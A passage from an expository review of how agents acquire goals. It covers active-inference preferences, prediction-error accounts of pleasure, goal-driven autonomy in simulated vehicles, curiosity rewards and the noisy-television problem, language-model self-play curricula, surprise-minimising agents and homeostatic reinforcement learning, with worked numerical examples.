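The agent can tell whether it has eaten, so the ambiguity is zero either way. Leaving has the lower score, so the agent leaves. Grimbly and colleagues' formula also has a setting that determines how strictly choices follow the scores. At 1, the agent would leave about 88 times in 100, and at a higher setting it would leave almost every time.

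Everything here depends on the 0.9, which the modeller supplied. Other values give other behaviour in the same room:

| Preferred chance of food | Risk of staying | Risk of leaving | More probable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.31 | Leave |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.02 | Leave |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.75 | Stay |

The agent with a preferred chance of 0.1 would rather go without food, so it stays in the dark room. It has the same mathematics and knowledge of the world as the agent that leaves. The formula explains how a preference for food leads an agent to leave the room, but not why the agent has that preference.

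The middle row is more favourable to the theory. An agent with a preferred chance of 0.5 has no preference for eating over not eating, yet it still leaves. Its two scores differ by 0.67 nats, which equals the information it gains by finding out whether there is food outside. The score therefore includes a kind of curiosity without anyone having to add it as a separate goal.

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2017), in *The feeling of grip*, accept the reply about hunger but think it leaves the harder part of the problem unsolved. Well-fed animals play and explore, and they enjoy it. Friston and colleagues can explain why a mouse in an unfamiliar maze should look around before choosing a route, because what it learns will help it reach food and avoid danger later. But this doesn't explain why the mouse should enjoy exploring.

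### How active-inference agents get their preferences

Most models of active inference include no process by which the agent acquires its preferences. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, report that researchers have paid this hardly any attention. The modeller normally has to specify the preferences in advance, which Torresan and colleagues consider equivalent to designing a reward function in reinforcement learning. Many larger active-inference systems take the reward from an existing task and make it the agent's preferred observation.

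Torresan and colleagues tested how much the specification of a goal matters. Their agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid and had four moves to reach the bottom right corner. Only 6 of the 256 possible move sequences succeed. Some agents had a hard preference, which put nearly all the probability on a single square, and others had a soft one, which also gave some probability to nearby squares. Some also received a separate preference for each step, which laid out a path. All ten agents with hard preferences and a path reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents given only the final goal took longer and kept making mistakes, although they discovered all six routes and learned more about the grid.

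Some of these mistakes came from the risk term. Suppose the preferences put 0.92 on the goal square and 0.01 on each of the others. The risk is 4.61 for each step at which the agent is certain of being on a wrong square, but 1.91 for each step at which it considers every square equally likely. A route that the agent knows will succeed passes through three wrong squares first and totals 13.9, while four steps into the unknown total 7.6. The agent therefore favors an unfamiliar route that fails over a familiar one that works, unless other parts of the calculation correct this. It does learn something by trying the unfamiliar route, but the example shows that matching a preferred distribution is not quite the same as wanting to reach the goal.

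*Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) covers agents that learn their model of the world with neural networks and can move continuously rather than from square to square. They still score a plan by combining the information they expect to gain with a preference over observations. Learning the model does not by itself supply that preference.

Noor Sajid and colleagues proposed a way for agents to learn their preferences in 2021. The agent first explores, then counts how often it observes each outcome and comes to prefer the frequent ones. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, begins to favour it, and ends up eating it every night, whether or not it tastes good. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, an agent that met obstacles more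 often than the goal learned to seek out obstacles.

This explains how a goal can get its content without anyone choosing it, as with the spaghetti. But it makes preferring an outcome depend on the same evidence as predicting it, so the agent can no longer expect one thing while wanting another. If designers give preferences a separate learning rule, as Junker and colleagues recommend, they need a signal that distinguishes good outcomes from frequent ones. That signal could come from a reward or, as in a 2022 method by Shin, Kim and Hwang, from an expert the agent imitates. In both cases, the goal's content comes from something other than prediction.

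Grimbly and colleagues let preferences change with the state of the body. Their simulated agent forages on a six-by-six grid with one food square and one water square. Hunger and thirst worsen at every step, and drinking puts the agent under water, where it loses oxygen. It dies if any of the three needs crosses its limit. In one condition, the thirstier the agent believes itself to be, the more it prefers water. In another, its preferences stay fixed, but it receives more precise signals about whichever need seems most urgent and less precise signals about the others.

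With neither change, agents survived for 56 per cent of an episode on average. Precise signals raised this to 83 per cent, changing preferences to 67 per cent, and the two together to 94 per cent. The gain from changing preferences alone was too uncertain to establish on these eleven layouts, but in a larger experiment on 72 other layouts, both methods helped on average. The comparison somewhat favours precise signals, because that condition gave the agent better data about its body and could protect its oxygen directly.

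Either mechanism could lead an animal to drink in time, so we can't tell from its behaviour alone whether a need changes what it wants or how clearly it perceives. The experiment also shows how a need can make one goal more urgent than another, but the researchers wrote the rule that turns thirst into a preference for water.

### Pleasure as the speed at which error falls

Van de Cruys, following earlier work by Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli, suggests that pleasure tracks the rate at which prediction error falls, which bears on Kiverstein and colleagues' question about play. If E is the error, the feeling has the sign of −dE/dt, so it is pleasant when error falls and unpleasant when error rises. A hiker whose thirst drops from 8 to 3 on a ten-point scale would enjoy the water more than someone whose thirst drops from 1 to 0 in the same time, although the hiker is still thirstier.

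On this view, the dark room is dull because prediction error there stays at zero instead of falling. The best places for an agent are those where its predictions are still poor but can improve, such as a puzzle slightly above its level. Designers have built artificial agents that look for prediction errors they can reduce. Kiverstein and colleagues argue that play feels good to animals for the same reason.

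Van de Cruys also considers adding Carver and Scheier's comparison between the actual rate of error reduction and the expected rate. That would explain why people feel little when they walk down a street, even though they are reducing countless small errors.

Some evidence supports the idea. Van de Cruys cites an experiment in which monkeys chose to see cues that signaled what reward was coming, although this didn't change the reward. In another, people responded to conflicting stimuli, such as the word "red" in blue ink. They found these unpleasant at first, but felt better after solving them than after solving easy ones.

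The simple version has trouble explaining why people enjoy entertainment that leaves them where they started. If a frightening scene raises the error by 5 and its resolution lowers it by 5, the displeasure and pleasure should cancel out. *Surfing uncertainty with screams* applies predictive processing to horror films, whose audiences pay to be frightened and then relieved. The version with expected rates does better, because viewers expect to be frightened, and relief can still come faster than they expected.

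Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, asked 101 people to choose repeatedly between two images that won or lost them up to five dollars, and to rate how they felt. The ratings depended on the money won and on how it compared with what the person had expected and with what the other image would have paid. The study doesn't directly test Van de Cruys's proposal, because the prediction errors were about money rather than sensations. But it suggests that doing better than expected is only one source of pleasure.

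Other researchers also tie feeling to a rate of change, but in a different quantity. *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (2024) summarises work in which a rapid fall in free energy goes with happiness and prompts the agent to learn faster. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) ties feeling to how quickly signals from inside the system change its overall sensitivity to small disturbances, and makes no use of prediction. If such a rate can explain feeling without predictions, the link between pleasure and predictive processing is weaker than Van de Cruys supposes.

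### Do human values rest on prediction error?

Gordon Worley proposed on an AI alignment forum that all human values rest on minimising prediction error. He described the brain as a hierarchy of control systems, each of which sends a positive signal when its error is small and a negative one when its error is large. In his account, "good" and "bad" are people's names for how these signals feel. He thought this explained why people find unpredictable strangers creepy, familiar things comforting, and changes to those things painful. He hoped the theory would also give AI researchers a definition of human values precise enough to build systems that respect them.

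One reader replied that people enjoy some surprises, and that evolution would have favored this. Engineers often improve a learning system by rewarding it for entering states it cannot yet predict, which is the opposite of what Worley's theory requires. The reader also warned that almost any competent agent will seem to prefer predictability. For example, a man who keeps ordering the same three dishes may do so because he likes how they taste, not because he wants to avoid surprise.

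The same reader objected that people can distinguish their goals from their beliefs. Someone who predicts that a friend will lend her a car plans her trip around it, while someone who only wants the car knows the friend may refuse, so she asks nicely and looks up the trains. If wanting and predicting were the same state, it would be odd for them to lead to such different plans.

Worley answered that surprise is bad in itself but can feel good overall if other control systems expect it and send a positive signal when it comes. He had less to say about goals and beliefs, suggesting only that people might notice the same thing in different ways and give it two names. When questioned further, he accepted that he was really describing a set of control systems with set points, many of which evolution had fixed because they helped people survive. This makes the theory more plausible, but prediction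 now explains little in it, because a set point that evolution fixed and that never changes in response to evidence is a prediction in name only.

### Ngo's goal-models

In February 2026 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in *On Goal-Models* that a goal is a model of how the world should be, similar in kind to an agent's model of how the world is. Predictive processing inspired the idea, which Ngo calls inchoate, and he says he doesn't really know what a world-model is.

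His main target is the utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on simple features such as how much people consume. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral, by contrast, has a rich sense of how the parts should fit together, but no idea whether a 30 per cent chance of one cathedral is better than a 50 per cent chance of another. She can still look at the drawing in front of her and see which change would bring it nearer to what she has in mind.

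Ngo calls this steering local, because it works best when the agent is already fairly close to its goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course by constant adjustment, but a schoolgirl who wants to become a chief executive first has to choose between plans. Ngo suggests that this choice also depends on a control loop, because people get the standards by which they choose from the outermost loop, which maintains their identity. Someone who thinks of herself as successful picks goals and plans that fit this picture, and avoids evidence against it. Powers had also put a person's conception of herself at the top of his hierarchy.

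A reader of Ngo's essay offered the decision transformer as a toy example of acting on a model of success. The network learns to predict recorded play, for instance from Atari games. To make it play, someone supplies the goal by specifying that the player eventually wins, then has the network predict the next action. It plays decently, although it has no reward function and doesn't learn while playing. It can also go wrong, because an action typical of winners may not be the one most likely to produce a win.

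Another reader asked where identities come from, and what makes one self-fulfilling prophecy preferable to another. Ngo answered that people prefer identities that fit the ones they already have, and that this chain ultimately goes back to whatever brought neurochemical rewards in the past. Once a person has a strong enough identity, she can hold on to it through a great deal of negative reward, as some people do under torture. This believably explains how a goal can persist after the rewards that produced it have stopped. It also traces the outermost loop to the brain's reward chemistry, and Ngo does not explain why only some events trigger that chemistry.

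## Artificial agents that form goals from prediction errors

Most active-inference agents keep whatever preferences their modeller gave them, which is a drawback for a machine that has to work alone. An underwater vehicle, for example, can be out of contact with its operators for weeks and may meet something that nobody allowed for when setting its task. Engineers have therefore built agents capable of goal formulation, which means adding a goal the agent did not have before. Many of these agents rely on prediction errors. Some treat a surprise as possible trouble and adopt the goal of removing its cause, while others look for goals that are likely to surprise them.

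### Goal-driven autonomy

Goal-driven autonomy is a design for agents that can change their goals when they detect possible trouble. Dannenhauer, Muñoz-Avila and Cox (2020), in *Expectations for agents with goal-driven autonomy*, trace the name to a 2010 paper by Matthew Molineaux and colleagues and adapt an example from it. A naval convoy is delivering equipment when an escort ship detects an unknown vessel. An agent that could only replan would look for another way to make the delivery. A goal-driven agent can also give up the delivery and send the ships back to port, or hold the convoy while the escorts identify the vessel.

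Such an agent has a planner that produces a list of actions and, for each action, the state of the world that should follow it. While the agent carries out the plan, it repeats a cycle of four steps, which Aha describes in *Goal Reasoning* (2018):

1. Discrepancy detection: the agent compares what it observes with what the planner expected.
2. Explanation: it looks for a possible cause of any difference.
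3. Goal formulation: it generates a goal that responds to that cause.
4. Goal management: it adds the new goal to those already waiting and selects the one to pursue next.

The "discrepancy" in the first step is a prediction error, because the planner's expectation is a forecast of the actions' results. Several researchers also call it an anomaly, which is less confusing.

Aha's group tested the cycle on a small underwater vehicle whose task was to survey an area and return. A simulated surface vessel crossed the area, making engine noise and, in some trials, sending out sonar pings like those of a ship hunting for the vehicle. The planner had predicted neither sound. When the vehicle detected engine noise, it inferred that a vessel was nearby and continued the survey. When it detected pings, it inferred that the vessel was hostile, adopted the goal of retreating to a safe point, and resumed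 the survey once the pings stopped. It responded correctly in all 25 simulated trials and in all six trials in the Chesapeake Bay.

The vehicle retreated because its designers had written a rule to retreat from hostile pings. The rule determined which goal the vehicle adopted, and the prediction error determined when. Aha points out that if designers could list the right goal for every situation, the agent would only have to look it up. He recommends goal reasoning for environments where nobody can write such a list. The trials with the vessel were simple enough that choosing a goal was close to looking it up.

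A more elaborate agent from the same group flies drones alongside a human pilot in simulated air combat. It watches for seven kinds of anomaly, including an incoming missile, low fuel and a target that has unexpectedly become easy to attack. The last example shows that an agent of this kind can form a goal from an opportunity as well as from a threat. The agent won 165 of 200 simulated battles, and lost 5, against an agent built with advice from former fighter pilots. Its designers gave it a set of desires, such as staying safe and disrupting the enemy's movements, and it judged its situation and plans by how well they satisfied those desires.

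An agent also needs to know what to compare with its observations. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) shows how this choice affects what the agent notices. Suppose an agent has to switch on several beacons. If it checks only that its last action worked and that the next one is possible, it will not notice an opponent switching off a beacon the agent lit earlier. If it compares the whole state of the world with the planner's forecast, it will notice the beacon, but unexpected mud will also set off the cycle, even far from the agent's route. If it checks only the accumulated effects of its own actions, it will notice the beacon and ignore the mud. The agent can also work backwards from its goal to find the smallest set of conditions that the rest of the plan requires, but for that it must already have a goal and a complete plan.

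### When a surprise is a problem

Even well-chosen expectations will produce surprises that don't matter. *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation*, by Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, gives the example of a roommate who unexpectedly hears loud music. The music is a problem if she is studying for an exam, but only an anomaly if she is doing her laundry.

In the formal definition, an anomaly d is something true in the observed state that was not true in the expected state. It is a problem if the agent already has a goal g that no plan can achieve without first removing d, and if an explanation traces d to a root cause that the agent did not intend. The second condition stops the agent from treating the results of its own goals as problems. Under this definition, a prediction error can produce a goal only if it blocks something the agent was already trying to do.

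Their main test simulates mine clearance in a harbour. Ships will cross the harbour along a single lane, and an underwater vehicle called Remus has to make the crossing safe. Remus starts with three goals: to clear the mines from one area of the lane, clear them from a second area, and return home. It expects mines only in those two areas.

On its way to the first area, Remus detects a mine before entering the lane. The planner predicted open water there, so this is an anomaly. Remus searches its memory for an explanation pattern that would make the mine a problem and finds none, because ships will not pass that way. It leaves its goals unchanged and continues. After clearing the first area, it sets off for the second and finds another unexpected mine, this time inside the lane. This one matches a pattern whose root cause is a mine at a location in the lane. Remus then adds the goal that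 there be no mine at this location, makes a plan to remove it, and switches to that plan.

The example fits the definition imperfectly, because a mine between the two areas need not prevent Remus from clearing the second one or going home. The mine endangers the ships, and although the designers send Remus out to give those ships safe passage, this is not one of Remus's three listed goals. Remus recognises the problem because the researchers wrote its explanation patterns by hand, along with the rule that turns an explanation into a goal. Under this rule, Remus works backwards through the causes until it reaches one it can affect, then aims to eliminate the object or actor responsible. It can therefore decide to remove a mine it has never seen before, but it cannot decide that the ships should use a different lane.

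Kondrakunta and colleagues compared the selective agent with an eager agent, which deals with every anomaly, and a baseline agent, which ignores them all. Six ships tried to cross the lane after delays of zero to two seconds of simulated time. When there was no delay, very few ships got through with any of the agents. After half a second, the selective agent had cleared the first area and some of the other mines in the lane, while the eager agent had spent part of its time on mines that no ship would meet. The selective and eager agents did almost equally well when the harbour had few mines, but at medium and high densities the selective agent got two more of the six ships across.

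In the second test, which involves no physical danger, the agent tries to raise the reputation of an institution that has 500 reputation points and a budget of $4,000. Each policy it enacts costs $25 and adds five points if the employees accept it. If they object, the agent can pay to settle the disagreement, which leaves the reputation unchanged, or ignore them and lose points. The loss depends on the intensity of the disagreement, a random number from 1 to 100. Ignoring a disagreement of intensity 30 lowers the reputation by 0.3 points, while ignoring one of intensity 90 lowers it by 11.7, more than the ten points gained from two accepted policies. The selective agent settles only the disagreements that could lead to a strike.

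The baseline agent's reputation was negative by the 50th policy. The eager agent settled small disputes as well as large ones, so its reputation was slightly higher than the selective agent's between the 50th and 120th policies. By the 140th, the eager agent had run out of money, and its reputation began to fall while the selective agent's was still rising.

Both tests support the claim that an agent with limited time or money should not respond to every surprise. Kondrakunta and colleagues accept that the eager agent would do just as well with unlimited resources. The tests give less support to the idea that an agent can work out for itself which surprises matter, because the researchers had put that knowledge into the explanation patterns. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues consider it an open problem how an agent should tell that an anomaly calls for no new goal.

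### Gershman's subjective function

A goal-driven agent that meets no anomalies carries out its original goals and stops. The psychologist Samuel Gershman is interested in agents that keep finding new things to do. In *Subjective functions* (2025), he proposes that an agent can choose its goals using a subjective function, a higher-order objective defined by the agent's own features instead of by an external task. His main example is expected prediction error, where the agent chooses the goal whose pursuit should turn out better than it currently estimates.

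The errors are temporal-difference errors, δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ), where V̂ is the agent's estimate of value when it pursues a certain goal. Add them up over the whole attempt, discounting each by the number of steps before it:

δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + … = (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) − V̂(s₀).

Nearly all the estimates cancel in the discounted sum of errors. The first error contains +γV̂(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γV̂(s₁). The estimates for later states cancel in the same way, leaving only the estimate for the starting state. The discounted rewards, averaged over the ways the attempt might go, add up to V(s₀), the true value of pursuing the goal with the agent's present skills. The expected sum of errors is therefore V(s₀) − V̂(s₀), the true value minus the estimated value.

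We can check this with a robot that is learning to open a door in two steps. It starts with a value estimate of 0.2, reaches the handle, where its estimate is 0.5, and then opens the door for a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the first error is 0 + 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25 and the second is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Their discounted sum is 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70. Because the reward came one step late, the true value at the start was 0.9, and subtracting the initial estimate of 0.2 also gives 0.70.

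If the agent has been too optimistic about a goal, the sum is negative, and the goal is unattractive. Suppose an agent can choose between a goal it has mastered, one it is able to learn, and one it cannot reach. Gershman also considers a mixed formula, in which the score is w times the true value plus (1 − w) times the expected error:

| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.7 |
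|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Learnable | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Unreachable | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.03 |

If w is the weight on value, the mastered goal scores 0.9w and the learnable goal scores 0.4 + 0.2w. The mastered goal scores higher once w exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57, so raising w shifts the agent from trying new things to repeating what it is good at.

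When the agent practises the learnable goal, its estimate catches up with the true value and the score falls towards zero. If the agent is also improving, the true value rises too, and the goal stays attractive for longer. Once the agent has nothing more to gain, it looks for another goal at which it could do better than it estimates. Bandura's objection that feedback systems stop once they succeed therefore does not apply.

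An agent can expect to be pleasantly surprised only if it has some evidence of a goal's true value that has not yet entered its estimate. If it knew that the learnable goal was worth 0.6, it should raise its estimate from 0.2 at once, leaving no surprise. One source of such evidence is the errors it has recorded in recent attempts. As Gershman notes, summing them gives an estimate that is correct on average but can vary a great deal from one attempt to the next. An agent whose estimates change slowly could use this sum to find out where they lag behind the true values.

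Other designs reward the size of an error, whether it is positive or negative. In the table, the unreachable goal would then score 0.1, higher than the mastered one. The difference is larger with a slot machine. If it pays 1 half the time and the agent estimates its value at 0.5, the errors are +0.5 and −0.5. Their average is zero, but their average size is 0.5, so an agent rewarded for the size of its errors would keep getting rewarded for playing as long as the machine paid out at random.

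Gershman describes an earlier system, built by Schembri and colleagues in 2007, that also used signed errors. It contained several "experts", each learning its own way of acting, and a selector that chose which expert was in control. During a "childhood" phase, the selector's reward was the chosen expert's temporal-difference error, so it favoured experts that were about to improve. This made the system more competent.

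Gershman's agent has more control over its goals than Remus does, because its choice depends on what it has learned so far. Two agents with the same formula but different histories will choose differently. But the formula only ranks goals, so something else has to supply the candidates and a reward for achieving each of them. The designer also sets w and γ. Gershman writes that the proposal is not yet fully worked out as a practical algorithm, and he leaves open whether an agent using it would master many goals efficiently or cope with a very large number of them.

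Rolf and Asada argue that an agent has to learn its goals from a reward signal it already has, because the statistics of its input cannot show it what is worth wanting. They prove that any reward function can be rewritten in terms of a distance between a goal and the outcome of an action, plus terms that depend only on the situation or only on the action. In one experiment, they rewarded a learning system only according to how visually striking things were. The system came to represent objects as goals, picked out its own hand, and began to reach. They had chosen the reward, but had not programmed reaching as a goal.

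### Curiosity and the noisy television

Researchers often add a reward for curiosity when the task reward is rare. A robot in a maze may get no reward until it finds the exit, so it also generates its own, called an intrinsic reward. The total is r = rₑ + βrᵢ, where rₑ is the task reward, rᵢ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much curiosity counts. The simplest choice for rᵢ is the robot's error in predicting what it will see next, which leads it to explore parts of the maze it can't yet predict well.

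An agent that seeks out prediction errors can get stuck watching a television that shows static. It can never predict the next frame, so its error stays high and it keeps watching without learning anything. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent that sought novelty with one trained to reach a given goal. The novelty seeker spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television. But the noise lowered the two agents' success rates by similar amounts, about 11 per cent for the novelty seeker and 8 per cent for the other.

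Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, instead reward the agent for improving its predictions. Their intrinsic reward is the logarithm of the error that the previous version of the agent's model would have made, minus the logarithm of the current version's error. If the error for a corridor falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the reward is ln 0.5 − ln 0.25 = 0.69. If the error for the static was 4 and is still 4, the reward is zero. An agent rewarded for the error itself would have preferred the static, because it would have received 4 for the static and 0.25 for the corridor.

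Static is noisy, so the error on a single frame can rise or fall by chance. Hou and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict the previous model's average error, and compare the current error with that prediction. Under simplifying assumptions about the noise, they prove that the reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned nothing. Agents with this reward visited more of a three-dimensional maze than agents with other forms of curiosity, and scored higher on Atari games.

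The prediction errors in Gershman's method concern reward rather than images, so static does not attract his agent. The agent expects no reward from watching static and receives none, so its error is zero. Both methods favour whatever the agent is getting better at, but an agent with Hou and colleagues' reward gets better at predicting its surroundings, while Gershman's gets better at achieving goals. Neither kind of improvement is automatically useful. A robot could keep getting better at predicting the traffic outside a window when its owner wanted it to find the exit, so the designer still supplies rₑ and chooses β.

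### Language models that choose what to practise

Developers have begun to use expected progress to decide what a language model should practise. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trained a small language-model agent in a text world where it could pick things up, grow plants, and raise animals. The agent had 25,000 goals, each combining an instruction with a set of available objects. About 80 per cent were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without the water needed for plants. Only about 25 goals involved growing a carnivore.

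The agent estimates its chance of success at each goal, now and at an earlier point in training, and scores the goal by the absolute difference between the two. It practises goals with higher scores more often. A goal whose success rate has risen from 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.3. A goal whose success rate has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6 also scores 0.3, so the agent returns to goals it is forgetting. Goals that it always achieves or never achieves score zero.

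Testing the agent repeatedly on 25,000 goals would take far too long, so Gaven and colleagues trained a second copy of the language model to predict success from a goal's wording. When the agent fails to grow one animal without water, the predictor also lowers its estimates for similar goals. On goals it had never seen, its estimates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately.

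After 500,000 attempts, this was the only method to reach a success rate of at least 90 per cent in every category without help from experts. A method that used categories drawn up by experts learned faster. It grouped all the impossible goals together and could easily discard them, whereas the agent without those categories had to try goals at random until it first succeeded. An agent cannot measure progress on a goal it has never achieved, so it cannot find a good starting point from progress alone.

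Progress on one goal is also a poor guide to how much that goal will help with later ones. In a survival game, an agent may soon stop improving at chopping wood, yet it needs wood for most of its tools. In *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026) therefore combined measured progress with a language model's judgement of how much each goal would help with others, and of whether direct practice was likely to work yet. They tested this on 256 written goals in Craftax, a game of survival and tool-making. When the aim was to do well on all the goals, some learners became only slightly faster, while others were still clearly ahead at the end of training.

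Researchers who ask a language model which goals are interesting or worth practising assume that it has learned people's sense of this from their writing. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compared models' choices directly with people's and found that they differed. A model's choices may still be useful if they lead to fast learning, but they cannot replace asking what people would want the agent to learn.

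In the systems described so far, designers wrote the list of goals. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that writes its own tasks and then tries to solve them. The model earns a reward for each task it writes, based on how much training on that task should improve it, and another for each correct answer. It needs no tasks written by people, but it needs an environment that checks whether each task is valid and each answer is correct.

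*Skill Self-Play* (2026) explains a simpler measure, based on difficulty. If the solver succeeds with probability p, the score for a task is

1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

A task that the model solves half the time scores 1, one that it solves nine times in ten scores 0.2, and an impossible one scores 0. This score is easier to calculate than progress, but it has a similar weakness to the curious agent in front of the television. The model would guess a coin toss correctly half the time, so that task would get the highest score even though the model could never get better at it. The full method rewards the proposer only for tasks that pass a validity check, and the solver cannot see the tests that grade its answers.

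These tests are all that the designer still contributes, and they are hard to do without. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) considers tasks such as creative writing, where no program can tell whether an answer is right. The model then cannot measure its success rate, so it may swing between trivial tasks and ones that are far too hard. It also tends to propose neat tasks like those common in its original training data, and to neglect subtle metaphors and rare logical paradoxes. A person can correct this by rating the answers or adding unusual tasks, but then the goals again come partly from outside the model.

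### Agents that seek stability

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, studied an agent that avoids surprise, whereas curious agents look for it. They found that whether such an agent does nothing at all depends on the environment. The agent keeps a running estimate p(s) of how common each state has been in the current episode. Its reward for entering a state is log p(s), which is lower for rarer states, so it does best by reaching a set of familiar states and staying there.

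In Tetris, new blocks keep falling whatever the player does, and an unattended board soon fills up in ways the agent has not seen before. To keep the board familiar, the agent has to clear rows. After training, it played without losing, even though it was not rewarded for clearing rows or penalized for losing. It did about as well as an agent rewarded directly for avoiding defeat. In a shooting game, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff braced itself against the ground at the edge, whereas novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off, which let them fall in more varied ways.

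Berseth and colleagues used entropy to compare the variety of states that different agents reached. In Tetris, a novelty seeker raised entropy by only 1.5 above random play, while a surprise-minimising agent lowered it by 11.9. In the Atari game Berzerk, the novelty seeker raised it by 17.2 and the surprise minimiser lowered it by only 2.9. A Tetris board changes even under unskilled play, so keeping it stable takes skill. In Berzerk, it takes skill to make anything new happen, so an agent can keep the game stable without learning much.

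An agent that minimises surprise over a whole episode may still accept some surprise at the beginning. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the trained agent searched for doors that led to a safe room and changed position each episode. The search exposed it to unfamiliar states, but the room itself was very predictable. During training, the agent needed an additional reward for visiting rarely seen states so that it would explore enough to find the room.

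*Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that can switch between seeking surprise and avoiding it. The agent tries each for whole episodes and measures how far the resulting entropy differs from that of an agent acting at random. Suppose acting at random gives an entropy of 10, and the agent can lower it to 4 but raise it only to 11. The differences are 60 per cent and 10 per cent, so the agent favours avoiding surprise. The designers assume that the agent's ability to change the amount of surprise is what matters, whether it raises or lowers it.

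A surprise-minimising agent learns to seek whatever it has seen often, so people can give it a goal by changing its memory. Berseth and colleagues filled an agent's initial memory with a Tetris board in a checkerboard pattern, and the agent arranged the falling blocks into a similar pattern. Designers also influence an agent's goals by choosing what it can observe. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that builds a shelter because the weather outside keeps changing. A robot with no sensors for heat, wind or rain would not be surprised by the weather and would have no reason to build a shelter.

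## Survival as the source of goals

Survival theories start from the fact that a living body must keep taking in energy and repairing itself or it falls apart, whereas a rock lasts without doing anything. Some outcomes are therefore good or bad for an animal even though nobody has written a reward function for it. An animal without shelter on a winter night may freeze to death, while a robot that builds a shelter only to keep its surroundings predictable loses some reward if the roof blows off.

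This also suggests where set points come from, which feedback and prediction theories had trouble explaining. Natural selection fixed the set point for body temperature without anyone choosing it.

Survival theories come in three versions, which mostly address different questions. The evolutionary version concerns the content of goals. According to it, natural selection built in the aims that helped an animal's ancestors reproduce. In the homeostatic version, the body's current need for stability determines what the animal seeks from hour to hour, which also explains when a goal becomes active. The enactive version concerns what makes something a goal at all. It holds that only a system that keeps itself in existence has anything at stake, so only such a system has goals of its own.

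### Selection, bodily need and self-maintenance

In an essay arguing that there is only one goal, Freestone describes a bacterium that lives in the light organ of the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The squid feeds it sugar, and its glow hides the squid from predators below, which would otherwise see a dark shape against the starlit surface. The bacterium would gain nothing by glowing in open water. Each bacterium releases a little of a signalling substance and glows only when the surrounding concentration is high, as it is inside a crowded light organ. It behaves as if it aimed to glow at home and stay dark elsewhere, but it has no nervous system and does not know what a squid is. Bacteria with this signalling circuit left more copies of themselves than bacteria without it.

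This kind of explanation accounts for a goal's content without assuming foresight. But as Juechems and Summerfield point out, it doesn't explain how an individual animal learns which actions will raise its fitness. A rat can't know how many grandchildren it will have, so it needs a signal that it can detect now to guide its behaviour. In the homeostatic version, that signal comes from the state of the body.

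Enactive philosophers, who hold that minds arise from a living body's activity in its surroundings, think an organism's standards of success should not depend on its ancestry. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama argue that the heart's function is to pump blood because the lungs, liver and veins rely on it to keep going, and it relies on them. The same dependence determines how fast it should pump. On the ancestral view, which they oppose, pumping blood is the heart's function because selection preserved hearts for doing it. If chemists assembled a living cell from scratch, its parts would have no functions yet on the ancestral view, because the cell would have no history of selection. On the enactive view, they would have functions from the start, because the cell would die if they failed.

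Hamidi and Deacon also argue that evolution cannot be the whole explanation, because selection works only on things that already maintain and copy themselves, so it cannot explain how the first such thing arose. As a candidate for that first thing, they propose a pair of chemical processes. In one, a set of catalysts help to produce each other, and in the other, molecules assemble into a shell. Either process alone would stop, because it uses up its ingredients or lets them drift away. But if the catalysts also produce the shell's molecules, a shell forms around them and holds them together. If the shell breaks, the reaction starts again and rebuilds it. A candle flame, by contrast, uses up the fuel that keeps it burning. Hamidi and Deacon consider this kind of self-repair the minimum for an agent that acts on its own behalf, but they acknowledge that it falls far short of a theory of human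 agency.

### Reward as the fall in distance from the set points

The most precise survival theory is homeostatic reinforcement learning, which Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed from Hull's idea that reducing a drive is rewarding. They describe the body's state as a point H, with one coordinate hᵢ for each regulated variable. The set points form another point, H*. The drive is the distance between the two:

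D(H) = (Σ|hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

When n and m are both 2, this is ordinary straight-line distance. If eating or drinking changes the body's state by K, the reward is the resulting fall in the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

Suppose the set points for food and water are (10, 10) and an animal is at (9, 4), so it is slightly hungry and very thirsty. Its drive is √(1² + 6²) = 6.08. What it earns depends on what it finds:

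| Outcome | New state | New drive | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units of water | (9, 7) | 3.16 | 2.92 |
| 6 units of water | (9, 10) | 1.00 | 5.08 |
| 9 units of water | (9, 13) | 3.16 | 2.92 |
| 1 unit of food | (10, 4) | 6.00 | 0.08 |
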